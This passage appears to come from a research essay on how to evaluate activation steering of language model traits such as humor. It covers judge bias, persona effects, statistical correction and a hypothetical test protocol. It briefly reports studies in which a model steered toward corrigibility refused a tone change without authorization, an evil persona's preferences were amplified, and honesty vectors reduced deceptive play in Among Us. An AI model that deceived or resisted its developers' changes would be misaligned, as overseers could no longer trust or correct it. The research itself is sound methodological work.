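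The individual scores are imprecise. Each is a correlation over ten averages, so a value as low as 0.33 could easily be chance. Each underlying effect is measured on about 20 test questions (a tenth of 200), so one changed answer moves it by 5 points. The difference between the two groups is more convincing than any one score because it is consistent across both models.

Abootorabi and colleagues also argue that a good match with the circle predicts these behavioral effects better than the accuracy gain does. On their main measure, across 14 combinations of method and model, the correlation was 0.84 for the match and 0.78 for the accuracy gain. That difference is too small to support the argument. The difference was larger, at 0.18, on a measure that used only the order of the effects.

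Part of the match with theory may come from the examples, most of which began as human arguments that annotators could label with several values at once. If many arguments about achievement also concern power, the two average vectors will be similar regardless of the model's values. When the researchers favored arguments with a single label, the correlation with theory on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, and the gap between the two groups of methods remained. Only about half of the new examples had a single label, so this did not remove all the overlap.

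### Whether a model's values should look human

One could object that Schwartz developed his circle for people, and a language model's values may be structured differently. A vector that captured the model's own version of achievement might then fit the circle badly without being a shortcut.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, offer some support for this. They had two small models answer value questionnaires under many assigned roles and interventions, and drew a graph of which values seemed to influence which others. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory. The researchers then steered Llama3-8B-IT by amplifying single internal features and checked which values changed:

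| Graph | Values it predicted would change | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's own answers | 74% changed | 46% changed |
| From Schwartz's theory, drawn by GPT-4o | 49% changed | 55% changed |

The theory-based graph did not help. But Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, and GPT-4o had to turn that into claims about causes, so the failure may come from GPT-4o's conversion rather than from the theory. The model's own graph also had an advantage, because the researchers built it using the same internal features they later amplified, though with different roles and questions.

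The objection holds for any single vector, since a humor vector that raises enthusiasm or lowers formality more than people would expect may reflect how the model links those traits. It explains the results of the value study less well, because that study applied all seven methods to the same models. If Qwen's values were structured differently from people's, accurate vectors from any method should have fit the circle badly. But vectors from four methods showed a partly human structure and those from the other three did not, which suggests that the optimized vectors missed part of the models' value structure.

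What they missed could still reflect the text rather than the model's values. The activation-based vectors come from a model reading human arguments, which are organized in human ways. Fitting the same kind of vectors to a separate text encoder, which represents a passage's content but makes no choices, would show how much of the circle comes from wording and topics alone.

### The same trait in a different persona

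All these tables describe a model in its usual role as an assistant, but users and developers often give models a character to play. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ when researchers extract them under different personas. The more the vectors differed, the more the effects of steering differed.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found more in common between personas. They built a vector from the tasks that Gemma-3-27B preferred as an ordinary assistant, then asked the model to choose between two tasks while playing each of six other characters. They added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Swapping the two moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5 to 95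 percent, averaged over the six characters. One of the characters was an evil persona whose preferences were somewhat opposed to the assistant's.

The researchers used a text encoder to check what the vector had captured. Under the evil persona, the model's activations moved in the vector's direction more for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, whereas the assistant showed the opposite pattern. The encoder's version showed no such reversal, so the content of the text alone doesn't seem to explain it.

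In open-ended conversation, however, the same vector made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but did not measurably change how evil the ordinary assistant was. Gilg and colleagues interpret the vector as representing what the current character likes. Testing for side effects on the assistant alone would have missed the increase in evil. A developer who plans to use a humor vector in a product where the model plays a character would need to measure its side effects again with that character's prompt.

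## Standards for an evaluation of trait steering

Early steering papers often showed that a vector worked by printing striking examples or by asking the model multiple-choice questions. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that a sound evaluation needs four properties:

1. It tests open-ended writing, because that is where people will use the steered model.
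2. It considers how probable the model's words were, not just which words came out.
3. It allows comparisons between different behaviors.
4. It includes an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

Two of their examples show what an evaluation can miss. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility, meaning accepting changes by its developers. When a question offered a choice between authorizing a more formal tone and refusing it, the steered model authorized the change. Without the choices, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. They also steered the model toward short-sighted decisions, and it still chose to wait a year for a better car. But at the deciding word, "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" each had a probability of 39 percent, so another run could easily have produced the opposite choice. Sampling several replies per question would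 reveal this.

Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the probability of prewritten replies that did or didn't show the behavior. Several vectors did worse than earlier reports had suggested. For corrigibility and short-sightedness, steering made the unwanted replies less likely, but it also made the wanted ones slightly less likely. If the score had been based only on the gap between them, the steering would have looked successful. One weakness of the method is that GPT-4 wrote the replies. For humor, it would measure whether steering made GPT-4's jokes more probable, not whether the steered model writes good ones.

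### Fifteen measures and 23 methods

SteerScope, the suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026 with their comparison of 23 methods, covers much more. One of its 15 measures is how clearly a reply expresses the target concept. Eleven track side effects on such things as fluency, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. The other three test whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. The side effects combine into one number:

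composite side effect = (1/11) × Σ (loss on measure j / range of measure j)

On two Gemma 2 models, stronger steering generally caused larger side effects. No steering method expressed the concept better than a written prompt without causing more side effects. This result did not depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. When Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, the result held in more than 99.8 percent of them for both models. With weightings concentrated on a few measures, it held in 89 percent for one model and 92 percent for the other.

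The suite also shows why one score isn't enough to test transfer. These are results for the smaller model on 0–2 scales, with prompts in English (the language of the training examples) and in four other languages:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
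| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering vectors built by difference of means, the usual method for humor, kept their full effect on the concept in other languages, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. An experimenter who looked only at the concept score would have concluded that the vectors transferred perfectly.

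Yang and colleagues chose each method's steering strength for this test using the same English prompts on which they evaluated it, and they acknowledge that this may somewhat inflate the results. Chance could have little effect on their average because it covered 500 concepts with ten prompts each, but it could affect a humor study with 20 questions much more.

### Choosing settings by the score that reports success

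Suppose a researcher tries a humor vector at four layers and four strengths, and each of the 16 combinations truly raises the judge's score by 10 points. Because there are few questions, each measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 16 independent errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero, a constant given by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The best-looking combination will therefore show an average gain of

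10 + 1.77 × 5 ≈ 19 points

On new questions, its gain would average 10. In practice, all the combinations are tested on the same questions, so they share some of their error. If the shared part is half of the error variance, the apparent gain is about 16.

Hu and Tang measured this bias in a related setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. When the models used the same 16 test items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

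Testing on new prompts guards against settings that scored well by luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of the judge's preferences. If the judge rewards exclamation marks, tuning will favor the layer and strength that add the most of them, and the same judge will reward them again on new prompts. The final scores should therefore come from a different judge, preferably people. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of collecting the activations for a vector, using the best result over a grid of layers and strengths. The main pattern held when a second judge rescored the replies, which supports the ranking of the methods, but the success rates are still the best of many attempts.

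A researcher can also choose settings without looking at the trait score. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the largest strength at which at least 90 percent of replies remain coherent at every candidate layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) selects the layer where activations with and without the trait are furthest apart, measured by d′. This worked for both open-ended writing and multiple-choice questions, but how well depended on which token the activations came from.

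### Prompts on which steering backfires

Steering can succeed on average and still fail on many individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Vectors built from each of seven types of prompt moved the model in the intended direction on average, but steering shifted it away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behavior.

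Steering was more reliable when the training examples pointed in similar directions inside the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) suggests that steering is unreliable for behaviors that a single direction represents poorly. Humor may well be one of these behaviors, since it takes many forms.

An average gain of 5 points in humor could mean that every reply improved by 5, or that two-thirds improved by 9 and the rest got worse by 3. Users would experience these very differently, so an evaluation should report the share of prompts on which the trait moved in the wrong direction as well as the average.

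This share is harder to interpret with a judge's ratings than in the multiple-choice study, where Braun and colleagues could read the probabilities directly. Suppose the true gain is 5 points on every prompt, but the measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Then 31 percent of prompts will seem to get worse although none did. Averaging over five replies per prompt in each condition would reduce this to 13 percent, if the error comes from differences between replies. The researcher should estimate how many apparent failures noise alone would produce before concluding that steering backfired.

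### A protocol for humor from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has a humor vector for a small chat model and wants to claim that it makes the model's answers to everyday questions more amusing to adult English speakers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first writes down the claim and what would refute it. For a humor vector, the claim is that steering raises readers' ratings of how much each reply amused them by at least 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the smallest gain worth claiming. The claim fails if the 95 percent interval for the gain lies entirely below 3, and remains unsettled if the interval includes 3. A second claim, that the vector adds more than surface markers of humor, fails if readers choose replies from a vector that adds only those markers at least as often as replies from the humor vector.

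The prompts go into three separate sets: 100 for building the vector, 50 for choosing the layer and strength, and 300 for the test. Once the settings are fixed, the researcher doesn't change them. The test then compares the humor vector with four alternatives:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model was already this funny |
| Random vector of equal size | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
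| Plain instruction to be funny | A sentence in the prompt works as well |
| Vector built from markers alone | The gain comes from exclamation marks and drum rolls |

"Equal size" refers to the vector after multiplication by the steering strength. Several random vectors are better than one, since some may damage the text more than others. SteerScope includes a subtler control, which shuffles the labels on the training examples before computing the difference of means. The resulting vector reflects how activations ordinarily vary but not the trait. Averaging over shuffled examples makes it short, so the researcher would have to lengthen it to match the steering vector.

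To build the marker vector, the researcher can copy a set of serious answers and add exclamation marks, chatty openings and drum rolls to the copies. The vector is the difference between the two sets. The researcher should scale it until it adds about as many markers as the humor vector does, because vectors of equal length may add very different numbers of markers.

The instruction has to ask for the same kind of text as the other conditions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) sets aside a comparison between two prompts because one allowed hypothetical answers, so the two no longer measured the same thing. Telling the model to perform a stand-up routine would create a similar problem. "Answer the question and be funny" is a fairer comparison. If this instruction produces funnier replies than the vector does, the vector may still have made the replies funnier,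 but there is less reason to use it.

The easiest way to match length is to ask for 40 to 60 words in every condition. Cutting replies afterward could remove a punchline. If steered replies still run longer, the researcher can also compare only pairs of similar length, and should report that result alongside the result for all pairs.

Readers then judge the replies to a random 100 of the 300 test prompts. For each prompt, they see two unlabeled replies in random order, one produced with the humor vector and one with an alternative. They say which amused them more, or that neither did, and then rate each one. Five readers per pair are enough to compare averages but not to rank individual jokes. An automated judge that has passed the two-by-two marker test can score the replies to all 300 prompts.

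As a second task, people should rate cartoon captions from the steered model. They should also rate traits that the vector might change by accident, such as enthusiasm and formality, and someone should check whether the model's answers are still correct.

Some traits can also be tested with a second task that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested an honesty vector in Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with a method called StTP and to 80 percent with one called StMP. But impostors would also lose more games if steering made them less capable, and StTP lowered the same model's scores on general tests while StMP largely preserved them. StMP's smaller increase is therefore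 better evidence that steering made the impostors more honest.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. Five people who read the same joke don't provide five independent tests of the vector, so the researcher resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 that people read, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every reply and rating that belongs to each drawn prompt.
3. Recalculate the gain.
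4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Crayton used this method for 300 matched cases that came from only 112 questions. But the method needs enough prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that most resampling intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and advises against using them below that number.

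### Correcting the judge with human ratings

Suppose the judge and the readers give these average scores to replies that both have rated:

| | No steering | Steered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| People | 28 | 38 | 10 |
| Judge minus people | 2 | 22 | 20 |

The judge is almost right about the unsteered replies but far too generous to the steered ones. The correction is

corrected gain = judge's gain − (judge's error on steered replies − judge's error on unsteered replies)

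The judge's gain is measured on the 200 prompts that people didn't read, and the errors are measured on the 100 they did. If the judge's gain is also 30, the corrected gain is 30 − (22 − 2) = 10. If it is 33, the corrected gain is 13.

This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which subtracts a judge's average error on human-rated items from its average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected average is unbiased for yes-or-no labels if the human-rated items are representative of the rest. This holds even if the judge is badly biased, and the researcher doesn't need to know why it is. An error of the same size in both conditions cancels out when they are compared.

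High overall accuracy is little evidence that a scorer's errors cancel when two conditions are compared. Crayton studied an automatic scorer that flagged false claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 score was 0.916 (1 is perfect), but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across six kinds of prompt. In one comparison, the scorer's labels gave a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while another model's labels for the same replies gave 2.3. Language models provided all the labels, so the second model may have been the one in error.

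Good agreement with people doesn't prevent false findings either. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was about 0.80 to 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge's ratings have little random noise.

Correcting a judge's scores with human ratings can also reveal an improvement that the scores missed. Arawjo simulated a prompt that made a chatbot's feedback better but shorter, and a judge biased toward long answers. The judge's scores showed essentially no change (−0.08 points out of 25), even though its ICC of 0.83 had made it look reliable. Correcting them with human ratings of 15 items per version gave a gain of 1.43 points.

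The method depends on several assumptions:

- People rate a random sample of the test prompts, and they rate both conditions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that labels from both can estimate or bound an error that differs between them.
- The researcher hasn't used these ratings to adjust the judge or the vector.
- People and the judge answer the same question on the same scale. The readers' average is the standard, so the correction can't remove a bias that the readers share.
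- Each vector and steering strength has its own error estimates. In simulations, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that applying one shared correction to two systems could be worse than no correction, if the judge's accuracy differed enough between them.

### Whether the judge is worth including

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that combining human ratings with a judge's gives a more precise result than human ratings alone if the judge is accurate enough. But the simple formula can make the result less precise. Suppose the gains measured by people and by the judge both have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts and correlate at 0.6. The 100 human-rated prompts alone would give a gain of 10, plus or minus 5.9. The corrected gain would be 10, plus or minus 6.7, because the formula adds the judge's noise.

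Arawjo's software avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it predicts people poorly. The best weight here is 0.4, which narrows the margin to 5.1 points. The benefit is equivalent to having people read more prompts:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of prompts that people read, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between people and the judge. In a comparison of steered and unsteered replies, ρ should be the correlation between their gains on each prompt. With n = 100, N = 300 and ρ = 0.6, the effective number is 132.

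Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Humor judges may fall well short. The best judge of the Oogiri jokes correlated with people's funniness ratings at 0.27, so its ρ² was 0.07. If the gains it measured correlated equally well with the gains people measured, having it score 200 extra prompts would help about as much as having people read five more. For humor, an automated judge may be more useful for discarding broken settings than for measuring the final result.

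### How much evidence each claim needs

Not every study needs the whole protocol. The table below is a proposal, not an established standard:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Steering raises this judge's humor score | New prompts, settings fixed beforehand, an unsteered baseline, coherence scores, and the share of prompts that moved the wrong way |
| The rise depends on the vector's direction | The same, plus several random vectors of equal size |
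| Readers find the steered replies more amusing | Blind human ratings of steered and unsteered replies to a random sample of new prompts, with length matched |
| The replies are funnier for reasons beyond known markers | Readers' ratings, plus a blind comparison with a marker vector |
| The model is funnier in general | Readers' ratings on at least two different kinds of task, one of them unused in building or tuning the vector |
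| The vector changes humor and little else | Readers' ratings of humor and of related traits, plus tests of accuracy and usefulness |
| Steering works better than asking for humor | Readers' ratings against a plain instruction, with side effects measured for both |

The main cost is readers' time. Comparing the humor vector with four alternatives on 100 prompts, with five readers per pair, takes 2,000 readings. At an assumed 40 seconds per reading and $15 an hour, that is about 22 hours and $330. Comparing the steered model's captions for 100 cartoons with captions from the unsteered model and the instructed model adds 1,000 readings and brings the total to about $500, not counting recruitment fees or ratings of other traits.

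A researcher can save money by first comparing steered and unsteered replies, which costs about $80. If readers see no worthwhile gain, the marker vector and the captions no longer matter.

Human evaluation is harder to afford in surveys of many traits. At $500 per trait, it would cost about $26,500 for the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues tested. Such a survey could instead use human readers for a random sample of traits and report results for the rest only as changes in a judge's score.
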